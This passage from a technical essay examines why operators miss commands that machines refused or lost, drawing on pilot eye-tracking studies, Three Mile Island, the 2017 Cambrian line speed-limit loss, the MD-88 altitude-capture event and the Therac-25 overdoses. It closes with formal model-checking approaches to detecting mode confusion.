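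Other pilots may notice an odd annunciation but not think it worth mentioning. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe signal detection theory, which distinguishes people's ability to tell a signal from noise from their readiness to report one. To apply it to mode annunciations, researchers would have to count false alarms as well as misses. A crew that questions every unusual label would catch more real errors but also spend a lot of time on correct labels.

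The experiments allow a rough estimate of how often a mode change leads to a useful check. If the four pilots who had the right descent mode in the 2007 experiment also looked at the annunciation, then 13 pilots looked and four of them (31%) did what was needed. Pilots in the study by Björklund and colleagues looked at 60% of mode changes. If the same 31% applied to those looks, only about 18% of mode changes would get a look that leads to the right action. This is close to the one look in five assumed in the earlier worked example, where the missing sign lowered an operator's belief that the command was executed only from 50% to 45%.

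The estimate combines two studies and is probably too pessimistic for simple displays. The descent problem involved the submodes of vertical navigation, the system that manages climbs and descents. Diez and colleagues found the annunciations for these submodes the hardest to recall, and some pilots in 2007 may have read the label correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw had noted that airlines taught pilots moving to a computerised cockpit only the basics of the automation and expected them to learn the rest on the job. A plain notice that the aircraft will not descend would be much easier to understand.

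For this reason, Mumaw and Billman recommend recording what pilots do as well as where they look. If a pilot restores the descent in time, the researcher can be fairly confident that the pilot saw and understood the problem. If the pilot does nothing, a knowledge test afterwards can help distinguish a pilot who never noticed the problem from one who noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Why a pilot might not notice

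Leveson observed that people do not usually notice a missing signal. One explanation is the feature-positive effect, the tendency to notice what is present more easily than what is absent. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) asked adults to work out from examples which patterns of symbols counted as "good". People found the rule more easily when the good patterns contained a particular symbol than when they lacked one.

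The idea fits the cockpit well, but it comes from a laboratory puzzle that had the participants' full attention. In the 2007 scenario, the only sign of one failure was that the pointer for the glide slope (the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway) disappeared. No matching failure added a sign to the display, so the scenario could not isolate the effect of absence. A proper test would block the same command for two groups of pilots and show a new symbol to only one group.

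People can also mistake an act they only intended for one they completed. Keeping track of what one has already done is called output monitoring. Goff and Roediger (1998) had participants perform some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagine others. In a later session, the participants imagined actions again, some of them several times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say later that they had performed it.

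The evidence on output monitoring also comes from the laboratory, and it explains a different error from believing that a refused command was carried out. A pilot whose command was refused correctly remembers pressing the switch but is wrong about what the machine did next. Output monitoring would explain a pilot who meant to press the switch, got distracted and later believed they had pressed it. The two errors can look alike in an accident, because in both cases the crew expects something that never happens, but a light in the button that confirms the press would help only the pilot who never pressed it.

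Studies of operators give more support to expectation as an explanation. People tend to look where they expect something to happen, and they can miss events they aren't looking for. In a laboratory experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the people following part of the action in a video failed to notice an unexpected event, such as a "gorilla" walking through the scene.

In the second of three situations that Pizziol and colleagues simulated, a gust pushed the aircraft over its speed limit just below its target altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. All ten pilots noticed that something was wrong. They said they had been watching the altimeter closely because the aircraft was about to level off, so they saw it keep climbing. They had not watched the altimeter as closely when the autopilot climbed by itself soon after take-off. But the pilots also had less to do the second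 time, and they all met the situations in the same order, so workload or practice may account for part of the improvement.

The pilots did not always act quickly after noticing the disconnection, even though they only had to press the autopilot button. They took their first useful action 3 to 37 seconds after it happened, and three of the ten still flew more than 500 feet past the target. The slowest pilot took longer to act than the Warsaw crew had between first contact with the runway and hitting the embankment.

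One result is hard to explain by expectation in this simple form, however. Pilots who have just selected a mode know which annunciation should change and roughly when, so they should look at it more often than after a change that the automation makes. Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference. Perhaps pilots look where they are unsure of what they will find, rather than where they expect a change. A pilot whose selections have worked 99 times in 100 learns almost nothing from the average look at the annunciation, but can still learn something from an altimeter approaching its target. Researchers could test this by having a simulator refuse commands more often for some pilots than for others and recording whether those pilots start to look at the annunciations more.

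## Displays that show the order instead of the result: Three Mile Island and the Cambrian line

The pilots in these experiments could have learned what the automation was doing from the mode annunciation, which was nearly always correct. Operators don't always have a correct display. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a light led the operators to believe that a valve had shut when it was open. On the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, a screen showed speed limits that no train was receiving.

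Both commands were lost rather than refused. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck, and on the Cambrian line part of a computer program stopped. The operators still made the same error as after a silent refusal, because they took the record of an order as evidence that it had been carried out and chose their next actions accordingly.

At Three Mile Island, unlike in the other cases, the plant's automatic controls sent the order to close the valve, and the operators only relied on it. The accident therefore shows how people read a command echo, but not how giving a command changes what they believe.

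### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of a tank called the pressurizer opened and let steam and water out through a drain pipe. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own water heated up, and the relief valve opened as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

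The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. According to the commission's more specific narrative of the accident, printed after supplementary views by members Pigford and Trunk (1979), the light indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The loss of power should have let the valve shut, but the light did not show whether it had. The light in the Air Force explosion that Leveson described had the same flaw.

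The plant had installed the light in response to the same valve sticking open a year earlier, but the light could not show whether the valve was stuck. This kind of light is easy to misdescribe even afterwards. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) writes in its public account that control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The operators read the light that way, but it could not show whether the valve had actually closed.

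In the first 100 minutes, about 120,000 litres of water, over a third of the reactor's coolant, escaped through the relief valve and a second line that the operators were using to drain water. The top of the core dried out and overheated, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The operators could have stopped the loss through the relief valve at any time by closing a backup valve, the block valve, on the same line.

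### Why the other evidence did not help

The operators had plenty of other evidence that the reactor was losing water. They found a separate explanation for some of it and did not recognise what the rest meant.

| Time | Sign | What it meant | How the operators took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4:01 | Water level in the pressurizer rises while pressure falls | At first, pumps were adding more water than the valve let out; later, steam in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer | The system had too much water |
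| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the containment building's sump | The tank that caught the discharge was overflowing | Water of unknown origin, which they stopped pumping out of the building |
| 4:20 | Neutron count above normal | Steam had replaced some of the water in the core | They did not recognise its meaning |
| After 5:00 | Coolant pumps vibrate severely | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | The pumps might break, so they switched them off |
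| First two hours | High temperature in the drain pipe | Hot coolant was still passing through the valve | A slight leak, and heat left from when the valve had opened |

The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct evidence about the relief valve. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But the operators testified that the pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the commission that the logs showed about 198°F before the accident, and that he remembered readings just over 200°F. The pipe was therefore already above the second procedure's limit before the accident. Zewe also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve opened and shut.

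These explanations would have been reasonable for a modest reading soon after the valve opened. Suppose the pipe is hot in 98% of cases when the valve sticks open and in only 2% of cases when it shuts. An operator who is 99% sure that the valve has shut should be only 67% sure after seeing a hot pipe. By tolerating the leak, the plant had lost most of the thermometer's usefulness. If leaks and leftover heat also make the pipe hot in 90% of cases when the valve shuts, the same reading should lower the operator's confidence only from 99% to about 98.9%.

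The actual temperature was still more informative than a simple "hot". Zewe recalled readings of around 230°F that morning, but the recorded data reached 285°F (141°C), well above anything he remembered from normal running. Leftover heat should also have faded, so an operator who found the pipe just as hot half an hour later would have had to rule it out as the explanation.

The operators at Three Mile Island had difficulty going back to check any one reading. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

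The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., and the commission could not establish who prompted them. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, recalled asking on a conference call whether the valve was shut. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, credited a supervisor from the next shift, but also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If Frederick's second version is right, they stopped the leak without knowing that the relief valve was open.

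In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. They too had wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, but the plant was running at only 9% power, so they had far less heat to deal with. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

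### How much the light mattered

The commission named the operators' reliance on the light as one reason they overlooked the other signs, but it did not treat the light as the only cause. Emergency pumps had automatically started adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute, and the operators cut the flow to less than a tenth of that. They had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, and the rising water level suggested that it was about to. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

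A light showing the relief valve's actual position would probably have led the operators to close the block valve early, but another event that morning makes this less certain. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. He did not notice two lights correctly showing that a valve was closed on each of the two lines from those pumps, so no water could get through. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Nobody discovered the closed valves for eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it shows that an operator can assume water is flowing because a pump is running, and miss a correct display of the closed valve beyond it.

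After the accident, the NRC required plants to show directly in the control room whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. The indication could come from a detector on the valve or from a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe.

A light that shows the order is still useful beside one that shows the valve's position, as long as the two are clearly labeled. If the controls have sent the signal to close and the valve is still open, the fault lies in the valve or its wiring, and the operator should close the block valve. If the valve is open and no signal has gone out, the operator can first try sending one.

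### Speed limits that disappeared in Wales

Trains on the Cambrian lines have run without lineside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and the highest speed allowed. The driver sees the speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

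According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch, a temporary limit reached the trains in four steps:

1. A signaller at the control centre in Machynlleth typed the limit into a terminal.
2. A server processed it and passed it to the radio block centre.
3. The radio block centre stored it.
4. The radio block centre included it in its radio messages to trains.

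The radio block centre also reported back the limits it was holding. The server compared these with the limits the signallers had entered, and the terminal marked each one with a green flag if the two agreed or a red flag if they did not. The designers therefore intended the screen to give state feedback, unlike the light at Three Mile Island.

The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, when it detected a conflict that it could not safely resolve. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory but not the permanent ones, so the server had to send the temporary limits again.

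At about 23:10 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted and the server sent nothing. One section of the server's program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in its database. RAIB could not confirm the cause, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service. But engineers reproduced the failure by stopping the same section on a replica of the system, and they found no other fault that matched the evidence.

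That section also passed the radio block centre's reports to the terminal, but only when something had changed. Once it stopped, the terminal kept the data from before the restart and showed seven green flags. The data links on either side of the server had automatic checks every half second and were working normally, but nothing monitored the section between them.

The signallers' procedure at this point was to compare the limits on the screen with a printed list and, if they matched, click a button to let trains run again. The limits matched, and the button was available, although the software should have disabled it. Normal running resumed at about 23:19. The signallers came away with a false belief even though they had looked for feedback and compared it with an independent list, which is more than many pilots did in the simulator studies.

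The one unusual sign on the screen was that, with the fault, the flags all came back together. After a normal restart, they turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch the flags return, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything odd. In the replica, an error message also appeared briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where no staff normally work. Anyone who had seen it at Machynlleth would probably not have understood it, because neither the training nor the manual covered it.

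Passenger trains started at 07:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers to cross the affected section reported nothing. At about 10:02, a fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. A person at a crossing who could see 200 metres along the track would have 24 seconds to get clear of a train at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018) reports that the driver of the fourth train then told the signaller that the limits were missing from his display. Drivers are supposed to learn the temporary limits from a weekly notice and report any that the display does not show, so all four drivers had a source of information that did not pass through the server. RAIB suggests that reliance on the display may override what drivers remember from the notice, though it does not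 say whether the first three noticed the missing limits.

When a technician restarted the system to reload the limits, the flags on the terminal were still green. A test train then ran over the line and received no limits. Staff got the system working by deleting the stored data and entering every limit by hand, and another test train then received the limits.

### A check that used the same path

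The signallers' comparison was part of the system's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to use. European requirements for this kind of signalling called for less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The designers had built the server to a lower standard and relied on a person looking at the screen to make up the difference.

The signallers' check works only if the screen still shows the true state when the upload fails. Suppose the upload fails after one restart in 1,000 and the signallers miss one such failure in 100. If the two errors are independent, trains run without their speed limits after one restart in 100,000, which at 11 restarts a year is about once in 9,000 years. If whatever stops the upload also freezes the screen, the signallers miss every failure, and the interval falls to about 90 years. These rates are invented, but the hundredfold difference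 between the intervals illustrates how much safety the designers had credited to a check that added none in this kind of failure.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, could have removed the problem. It had based the Cambrian safety documents on a similar system for a French high-speed line. Before the French line opened, engineers changed its radio block centre to keep temporary limits in permanent memory, so that nobody would need to verify them after a restart. Ansaldo STS told investigators that it thought the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen. Under the written requirements, the display had to agree with the radio block centre, but its data did not have to travel by a separate path. The engineers in Spain who wrote the software probably never knew that a separate path mattered.

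RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Hitachi STS, which had taken over the supplier, to fix the radio block centre so that it would hold the correct limits after a restart. It also asked the company to review how it designs safety software, including the need for separate data paths and for error messages that reach users. It asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to check such systems more thoroughly when it buys them, share lessons from software failures, and save the data needed for investigations.

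Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, reports that the radio block centre has stored temporary limits in permanent memory since May 2022, and that tests showed the 2017 failure could no longer occur. This removes the need to send the limits again, which is better than warning signallers to check the same screen more carefully. Stewart also acknowledges that no amount of testing can guarantee what the software will do, and that the case for its safety rests mainly on compliance with design standards. Earlier editions of those standards applied to the original project, so the strength of that case depends on people applying them better than before.

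### Orders that must stay in force

The order to the relief valve should have taken effect at one particular moment, when the operators had a reason to look at the panel. A speed limit is a standing order that has to keep working for months. A signaller may enter it, confirm that trains receive it and correctly believe that it is in force. If it lapses later, that belief becomes false even though the signaller has done nothing new.

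The arithmetic also differs from the earlier valve example, where an operator without feedback could keep the same confidence, e, that a command had worked. Confidence in a standing order should fall each time something happens that could cancel it. The limit that the fourth train broke had been in place since 2014. At 11 restarts a year for three years, with an invented 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the limit each time, a signaller who never checked should be only about 97% sure that it still applied. Nothing in the control room would prompt the signaller to become less sure over time.

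The Cambrian procedure sensibly used a restart as a prompt to check. Once that check had given the wrong result, the signallers had no reason to check again before the first train or the second. An error message would have alerted them if they had tried to enter or change a limit, but on an ordinary morning they had no need to. Pilots can likewise have no reason to recheck an autopilot set to hold an altitude or an autothrottle set to hold a speed, as the pilot of Asiana flight 214 found when the autothrottle stopped controlling the airspeed.

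To the drivers, a lapsed limit looked like ordinary track where no limit had ever applied. They could detect it only by remembering that something should have been on the screen, and people tend to overlook that kind of absence. A limit that appeared by mistake would have slowed the train, so drivers would have noticed it at once. Drivers are therefore much more likely to report errors in the safe direction than errors in the dangerous one, and a low number of complaints is little evidence that limits rarely go missing.

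Leveson recommended that commands expire so that old ones would not linger and execute unexpectedly. A speed limit that expired unnoticed would recreate the Cambrian failure, but a deadline for renewing it could be useful because it would give someone a reason to check it. Under rail industry standards, a temporary limit should not normally last more than six months. Network Rail had kept the seven limits for longer because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had made them permanent, the radio block centre would have stored them in memory that survived restarts. RAIB made no recommendation about this because it held that the signalling should enforce temporary limits as reliably as permanent ones.

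HS1, a British high-speed line, uses a different arrangement, which its operator described to the regulator after the incident. The trackside computers that enforce the speed limits also store them, and the signallers' display loads its information from those computers when it restarts. Staff can also set a limit with a switch beside the line and padlock the switch in position, so that the limit survives a loss of power. The signallers' display can still fail on such a line, but a restart alone should not leave it showing limits that the trackside computers have lost.

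After the incident, staff at Machynlleth began checking every day that trains were receiving the limits, and added a check after each restart. If a limit lapsed at a random time and only the daily check could reveal it, trains would run without it for 12 hours on average. In 2017, the driver exposed the fault after about 11 hours.

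## Finding the mismatch by formal analysis: a missed altitude and the Therac-25

On the Cambrian line, trains had already run without their speed limits by the time engineers worked out why the signallers' screen was wrong. Some computer scientists try to find such mismatches before anyone uses the machine. They write exact rules for how the machine behaves and for how its operator believes it behaves, then search for a sequence of events after which the two differ. They often test this method on a case in which an airline crew missed an altitude in a simulator.

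### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Everett Palmer of NASA described the event in 1995. It was one of five altitude deviations that researchers observed when twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed the altitude capture, so the autopilot would level off there. The captain also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that switched the autopilot to climbing at a constant airspeed. The capture stayed armed.

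Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot switched by itself to its levelling-off mode, labelled ALT CAP, and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot left ALT CAP and climbed at the new rate. Because the capture was disarmed, the autopilot was no longer set to level off at 5,000 feet.

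As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, but the captain's own later command cancelled it. The order to level off was therefore a lost command, although nothing had broken. If the captain had turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, only the rate of climb would have changed.

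The mode annunciation was correct throughout. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide on the case, shows the pilot checking the altimeter, the vertical speed and the annunciation, then reaching for the wheel to make the level-off less abrupt. The mode changes while the pilot is reaching, and nobody can notice a new label and stop a movement in a tenth of a second.

The captain then had roughly 14 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, assuming it began climbing at the new rate at once. According to Rushby, the only indication of danger was that the window for armed modes had changed from "ALT" to blank. But this window also goes blank during every normal level-off, so a pilot has to read it together with the window for the current mode. A blank window means that the aircraft is levelling off if the current mode is ALT CAP, but that nothing will stop the climb if the current mode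 is vertical speed. Pilots in the eye-tracking studies often looked at neither window in that amount of time.

### Two sets of rules, one sequence of events

Rushby describes the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the rules for moving between them. He tracks only which of four modes controls the climb and whether the capture is armed. He leaves out altitude and speed and represents the flight itself with two events, "near the target" and "at the target".

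The operator's model is even smaller and represents only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target altitude. Rushby assumes that a pilot might reasonably hold two beliefs. The first is that the mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The second is that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot cancels it.

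| Event | Autopilot | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and not armed | Expectation switches on or off |
| Pilot selects airspeed, vertical speed or altitude hold (three separate events) | Mode changes | No change |
| Aircraft nears the target | If the capture is armed, mode becomes ALT CAP and the capture disarms | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the target | If the mode is ALT CAP or the capture is armed, mode becomes altitude hold and the capture disarms | Expectation ends |

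The two descriptions differ because the pilot's has no ALT CAP mode. That alone is harmless, since a good mental model leaves out details the operator doesn't need. Rushby therefore counts the two as agreeing if the pilot expects a level-off exactly when the capture is armed or the mode is ALT CAP.

He then gives both sets of rules to a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events. It starts from the initial state, applies each of the six events, and does the same from every new state it reaches, until it finds a disagreement or runs out of states. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the 1990s:

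| Step | Mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

These are the essential steps of the simulator event. Rushby does not claim that his model matches the real MD-88 autopilot in other respects, because he wanted only to explain the method.

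### Repairs that cause new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had already found the same problem in 1997 by reading a formal description of the autopilot and looking for mode changes that the pilot does not command. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Rushby tested this repair with the model checker and then had to make two more repairs.

| Design | What the model checker found |
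|---|---|
| The capture stays armed until the autopilot holds an altitude | If the pilot selects altitude hold on the way up, the capture disarms, but the pilot still expects it to work |
| Altitude hold only suspends the capture | If the pilot presses the capture button again during ALT CAP, the capture disarms, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
| The autopilot also ignores the capture button during ALT CAP | No disagreement in any of the seven states it can reach |

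The hand analysis had missed the first of these new surprises, though Leveson and Palmer did warn that their repair might upset other functions.

In the last repair, the autopilot silently ignores the button during ALT CAP. Rushby chose this for simplicity and says that the best solution is not obvious. In his rules, the condition that makes the autopilot ignore the button also stops the pilot's expectation from changing, so he in effect assumes that a pilot who presses it during ALT CAP knows that the press did nothing. Leveson and Thomas instead expect a person who gives a command to assume that the machine has carried it out. If the pilot's expectation changes with every press, the pilot and the autopilot can still disagree. The pilot arms the capture, presses the button again as the aircraft nears the target, and believes the level-off is cancelled, but the aircraft levels off anyway.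 This is less serious than climbing into someone else's airspace, but the program reported no error only because its rules excluded the belief that a refused command tends to produce.

Rushby also tests a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. The model checker then reports many errors. They disappear when he adds a light that is on exactly while the capture is armed, has the pilot look at it before every action, and requires the pilot's expectation to match the system's state only just after each action. Real pilots check indicators much less reliably, and a look before pressing a button can't show that the press had no effect. A pilot who looked again afterwards would see the light still on.

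### A correction that reached half the machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tissue, X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents, including two in Tyler, Texas.

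On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. Most treatments used X-rays, so this was a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed the corrected mode, "verified" parameters and "beam ready", and she switched on the beam.

After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The hospital's only explanation of the malfunction was a sheet that called it a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again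 with the same message.

The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second beam hit him. The operator, outside the shielded room, could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads on a spot about a centimetre across, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the hospital put the machine back into use. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. That patient died three weeks later.

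The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. The malfunction depended on editing quickly, and Hager needed practice to type fast enough.

The program began setting up the machine once it registered that the entries were complete, even if the operator then went back to edit them. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about 8 seconds, split into several short delays. During a delay, the program checked for edits only while a flag showed that it was setting the magnets, and it cleared that flag during the first delay, so it missed any edits the operator made during later delays. A separate part of the program still read the corrected mode and moved the turntable, which positions equipment in the beam, to match. The turntable was then set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and the software apparently had no check that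 compared the two.

The letter on the screen was a command echo, but the words "verified" and "beam ready" made it look like state feedback. The dose reading was also misleading, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose. An AECL engineer said this overload caused a frying sound that the second patient heard.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software flaw but injured nobody, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from starting. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited their entries in unusual ways sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week. In 1987, AECL announced changes to the Therac-25, including a new hardware circuit. Leveson and Turner explain that this circuit stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, whatever the software does.

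### What the operator could have known

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, analyse the Tyler accidents with a logic of knowledge. In this logic, an operator knows a fact at a given moment if and only if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible history of the system, when she has the same information.

The analysis compares two histories. In one, the operator enters the data and corrects it, the machine processes the correction, and she starts the treatment. In the other, the machine processes only the original data before she starts. The screen shows the same thing at the end of both, so in neither history can she know whether the treatment is right. Even when a correction succeeded and her belief was true, she had no information that would have revealed a failure.

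This definition assumes an ideal reasoner who draws every possible conclusion. People don't, so Moses and Shamo add a limited operator, who starts from what the display shows, draws immediate conclusions, and then applies one round of rules learned in training. They prove that if the displayed facts and the rules are all true, this operator never knows anything the ideal reasoner does not. Even the ideal reasoner could not detect the bad treatment, so only a change to the machine, not more training, could have helped.

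The same test has a different result for the MD-88. During a climb, the annunciation differs depending on whether the capture is armed or cancelled, so a pilot who read it and knew the rules could have known that the aircraft would not level off. Better training might therefore have helped that captain.

Moses and Shamo propose that any edit should block treatment and turn the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the new data. They prove that in their model the operator would then know when treatment is safe. But in that model the machine registers every edit, whereas at Tyler the part of the program that set the beam never registered the operator's edit. An indicator driven by that part would have shown "ready", much as the Cambrian terminal showed green flags. A dependable indicator would have to compare the mode on the screen with the actual positions of the turntable and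 magnets.

Their model also ends when treatment starts, so it leaves out Malfunction 54. By their definition, the message could not have let the operator know that the dose was too high, because it also appeared when the dose was too low. It could have let her know that the dose was wrong if anyone had given her the technician's explanation. Knowing that might have stopped her from pressing the key to proceed.

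### How to define a refusal

Rushby compares modes, which are internal to the machine, whereas Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, start from events that people can observe. A mode confusion occurs when the machine's observed behaviour does not match the operator's model of it. Their rule for designers is that "the user must not be surprised", and they point out that people can be surprised either when the machine does something they thought impossible or when it fails to do something they thought it had to do.

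To express both, they borrow two ideas from CSP, a mathematical language for describing processes. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process may refuse after s. A machine M matches an operator's model O if

traces(M) ⊆ traces(O) and failures(M) ⊆ failures(O).

In words, the machine never does anything that the operator's model rules out, and it can always do what must be possible according to that model. The full definition also accounts for what the operator can perceive and covers only behaviour that matters for safety.

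The Warsaw landing shows why the second condition is necessary. Let s be "the right wheels touch down, the pilot selects reverse thrust". After s, the A320 could refuse the event "the reversers open". The crew believed that both sides were down and expected the reversers to open, so their model contained no such failure. The definition counts this mismatch as a mode confusion. A comparison of traces alone, which even a machine that never did anything would pass, would have missed it because the crew also considered s possible.

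Designers can remove such a mismatch by changing the machine or by changing what operators expect. If the Warsaw pilots had known that the reversers might stay shut until both struts had shortened, and had allowed for this, their model would have included the refusal. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion has a loophole, because it lets the machine do anything in situations where operators know that they don't know what will happen. Under this definition, an operator who expects nothing in particular can never suffer a mode confusion, even though that operator couldn't plan a landing.

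They also show that the surprise may come well after the mistake. In their example, the operator's model lacks one of the machine's modes. The model becomes wrong at the second input, but the machine's output matches what the operator expects until the fourth. The MD-88 captain's model became wrong when the wheel was turned, but the captain didn't notice until 5,000 feet.

### Whose model?

This analysis requires a written model of what an operator believes. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that getting one from a real person is difficult and expensive. People keep learning and forgetting, and during a task they use only the part of their knowledge that seems relevant.

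According to Rushby, an analyst can work from a plausible model drawn from training material and doesn't need to know the beliefs of any particular operator, because a machine that violates that model will probably surprise someone. Bredereke and Lankenau quote his view that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible model could describe it accurately.

This works better for some surprises than for others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases. One written model may be close to what most pilots believe when 86% can explain the automation, but when only 19% can, a correct manual describes the beliefs of a small minority, and the other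 pilots may be wrong in different ways.

The result can depend on which model of the pilot's beliefs the analyst chooses. If Rushby had given his pilot the full rule about ALT CAP, the program would have found no mismatch, even though the same autopilot had surprised a real captain. A finding of no error therefore applies only to an operator with the beliefs the analyst wrote down, and Rushby presents the method as a way to find faults, not to prove that there are none. He suggests trying several models, such as a training manual with the rarely used rules removed, or an A320 pilot's beliefs checked against the rules of an A340. He acknowledges that none of them would cover a pilot who knows the rules but is too busy to recall them.

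### Machines too large to list

Rushby's examples have between 7 and 14 states. Each independent yes-or-no fact an analyst adds to a description doubles the number of possible states. He reports that programs like his routinely handle tens of millions of states, enough for only about 25 such facts. Representing altitude to the nearest foot, up to 40,000 feet, would take about 15 of them.

This is why Rushby replaced altitude with two events. His rules allow impossible flights, in which the aircraft reaches the target altitude before it gets near it. These extra behaviours are safe in a search for forbidden states, because the model still includes everything the real machine can do. If the model never reaches a forbidden state, the real machine won't either. If the search finds an impossible flight, the analyst adds detail to the model and runs the search again. But Rushby notes that this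 reasoning fails for claims that something will eventually happen, and "the machine will carry out this command" is such a claim. He avoids the problem by checking whether the autopilot is set to level off, not whether the aircraft ever does.

Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, recommends "infinite bounded" model checkers, newer tools that can handle quantities such as altitude without listing every value. They search only sequences up to a chosen length, so they miss any surprise that needs a longer one. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combine a model checker with a simulation so that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

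A model checker could probably have found the Therac-25's flaw without timing information or a fast typist. It tries events in every order, so it would have tried an edit both before and after the program cleared its flag. But someone would have had to include the flag in the description of the system, and an analyst working from the operator's manual would have had no reason to. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. According to Leveson and Turner, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion without justifying the figure.

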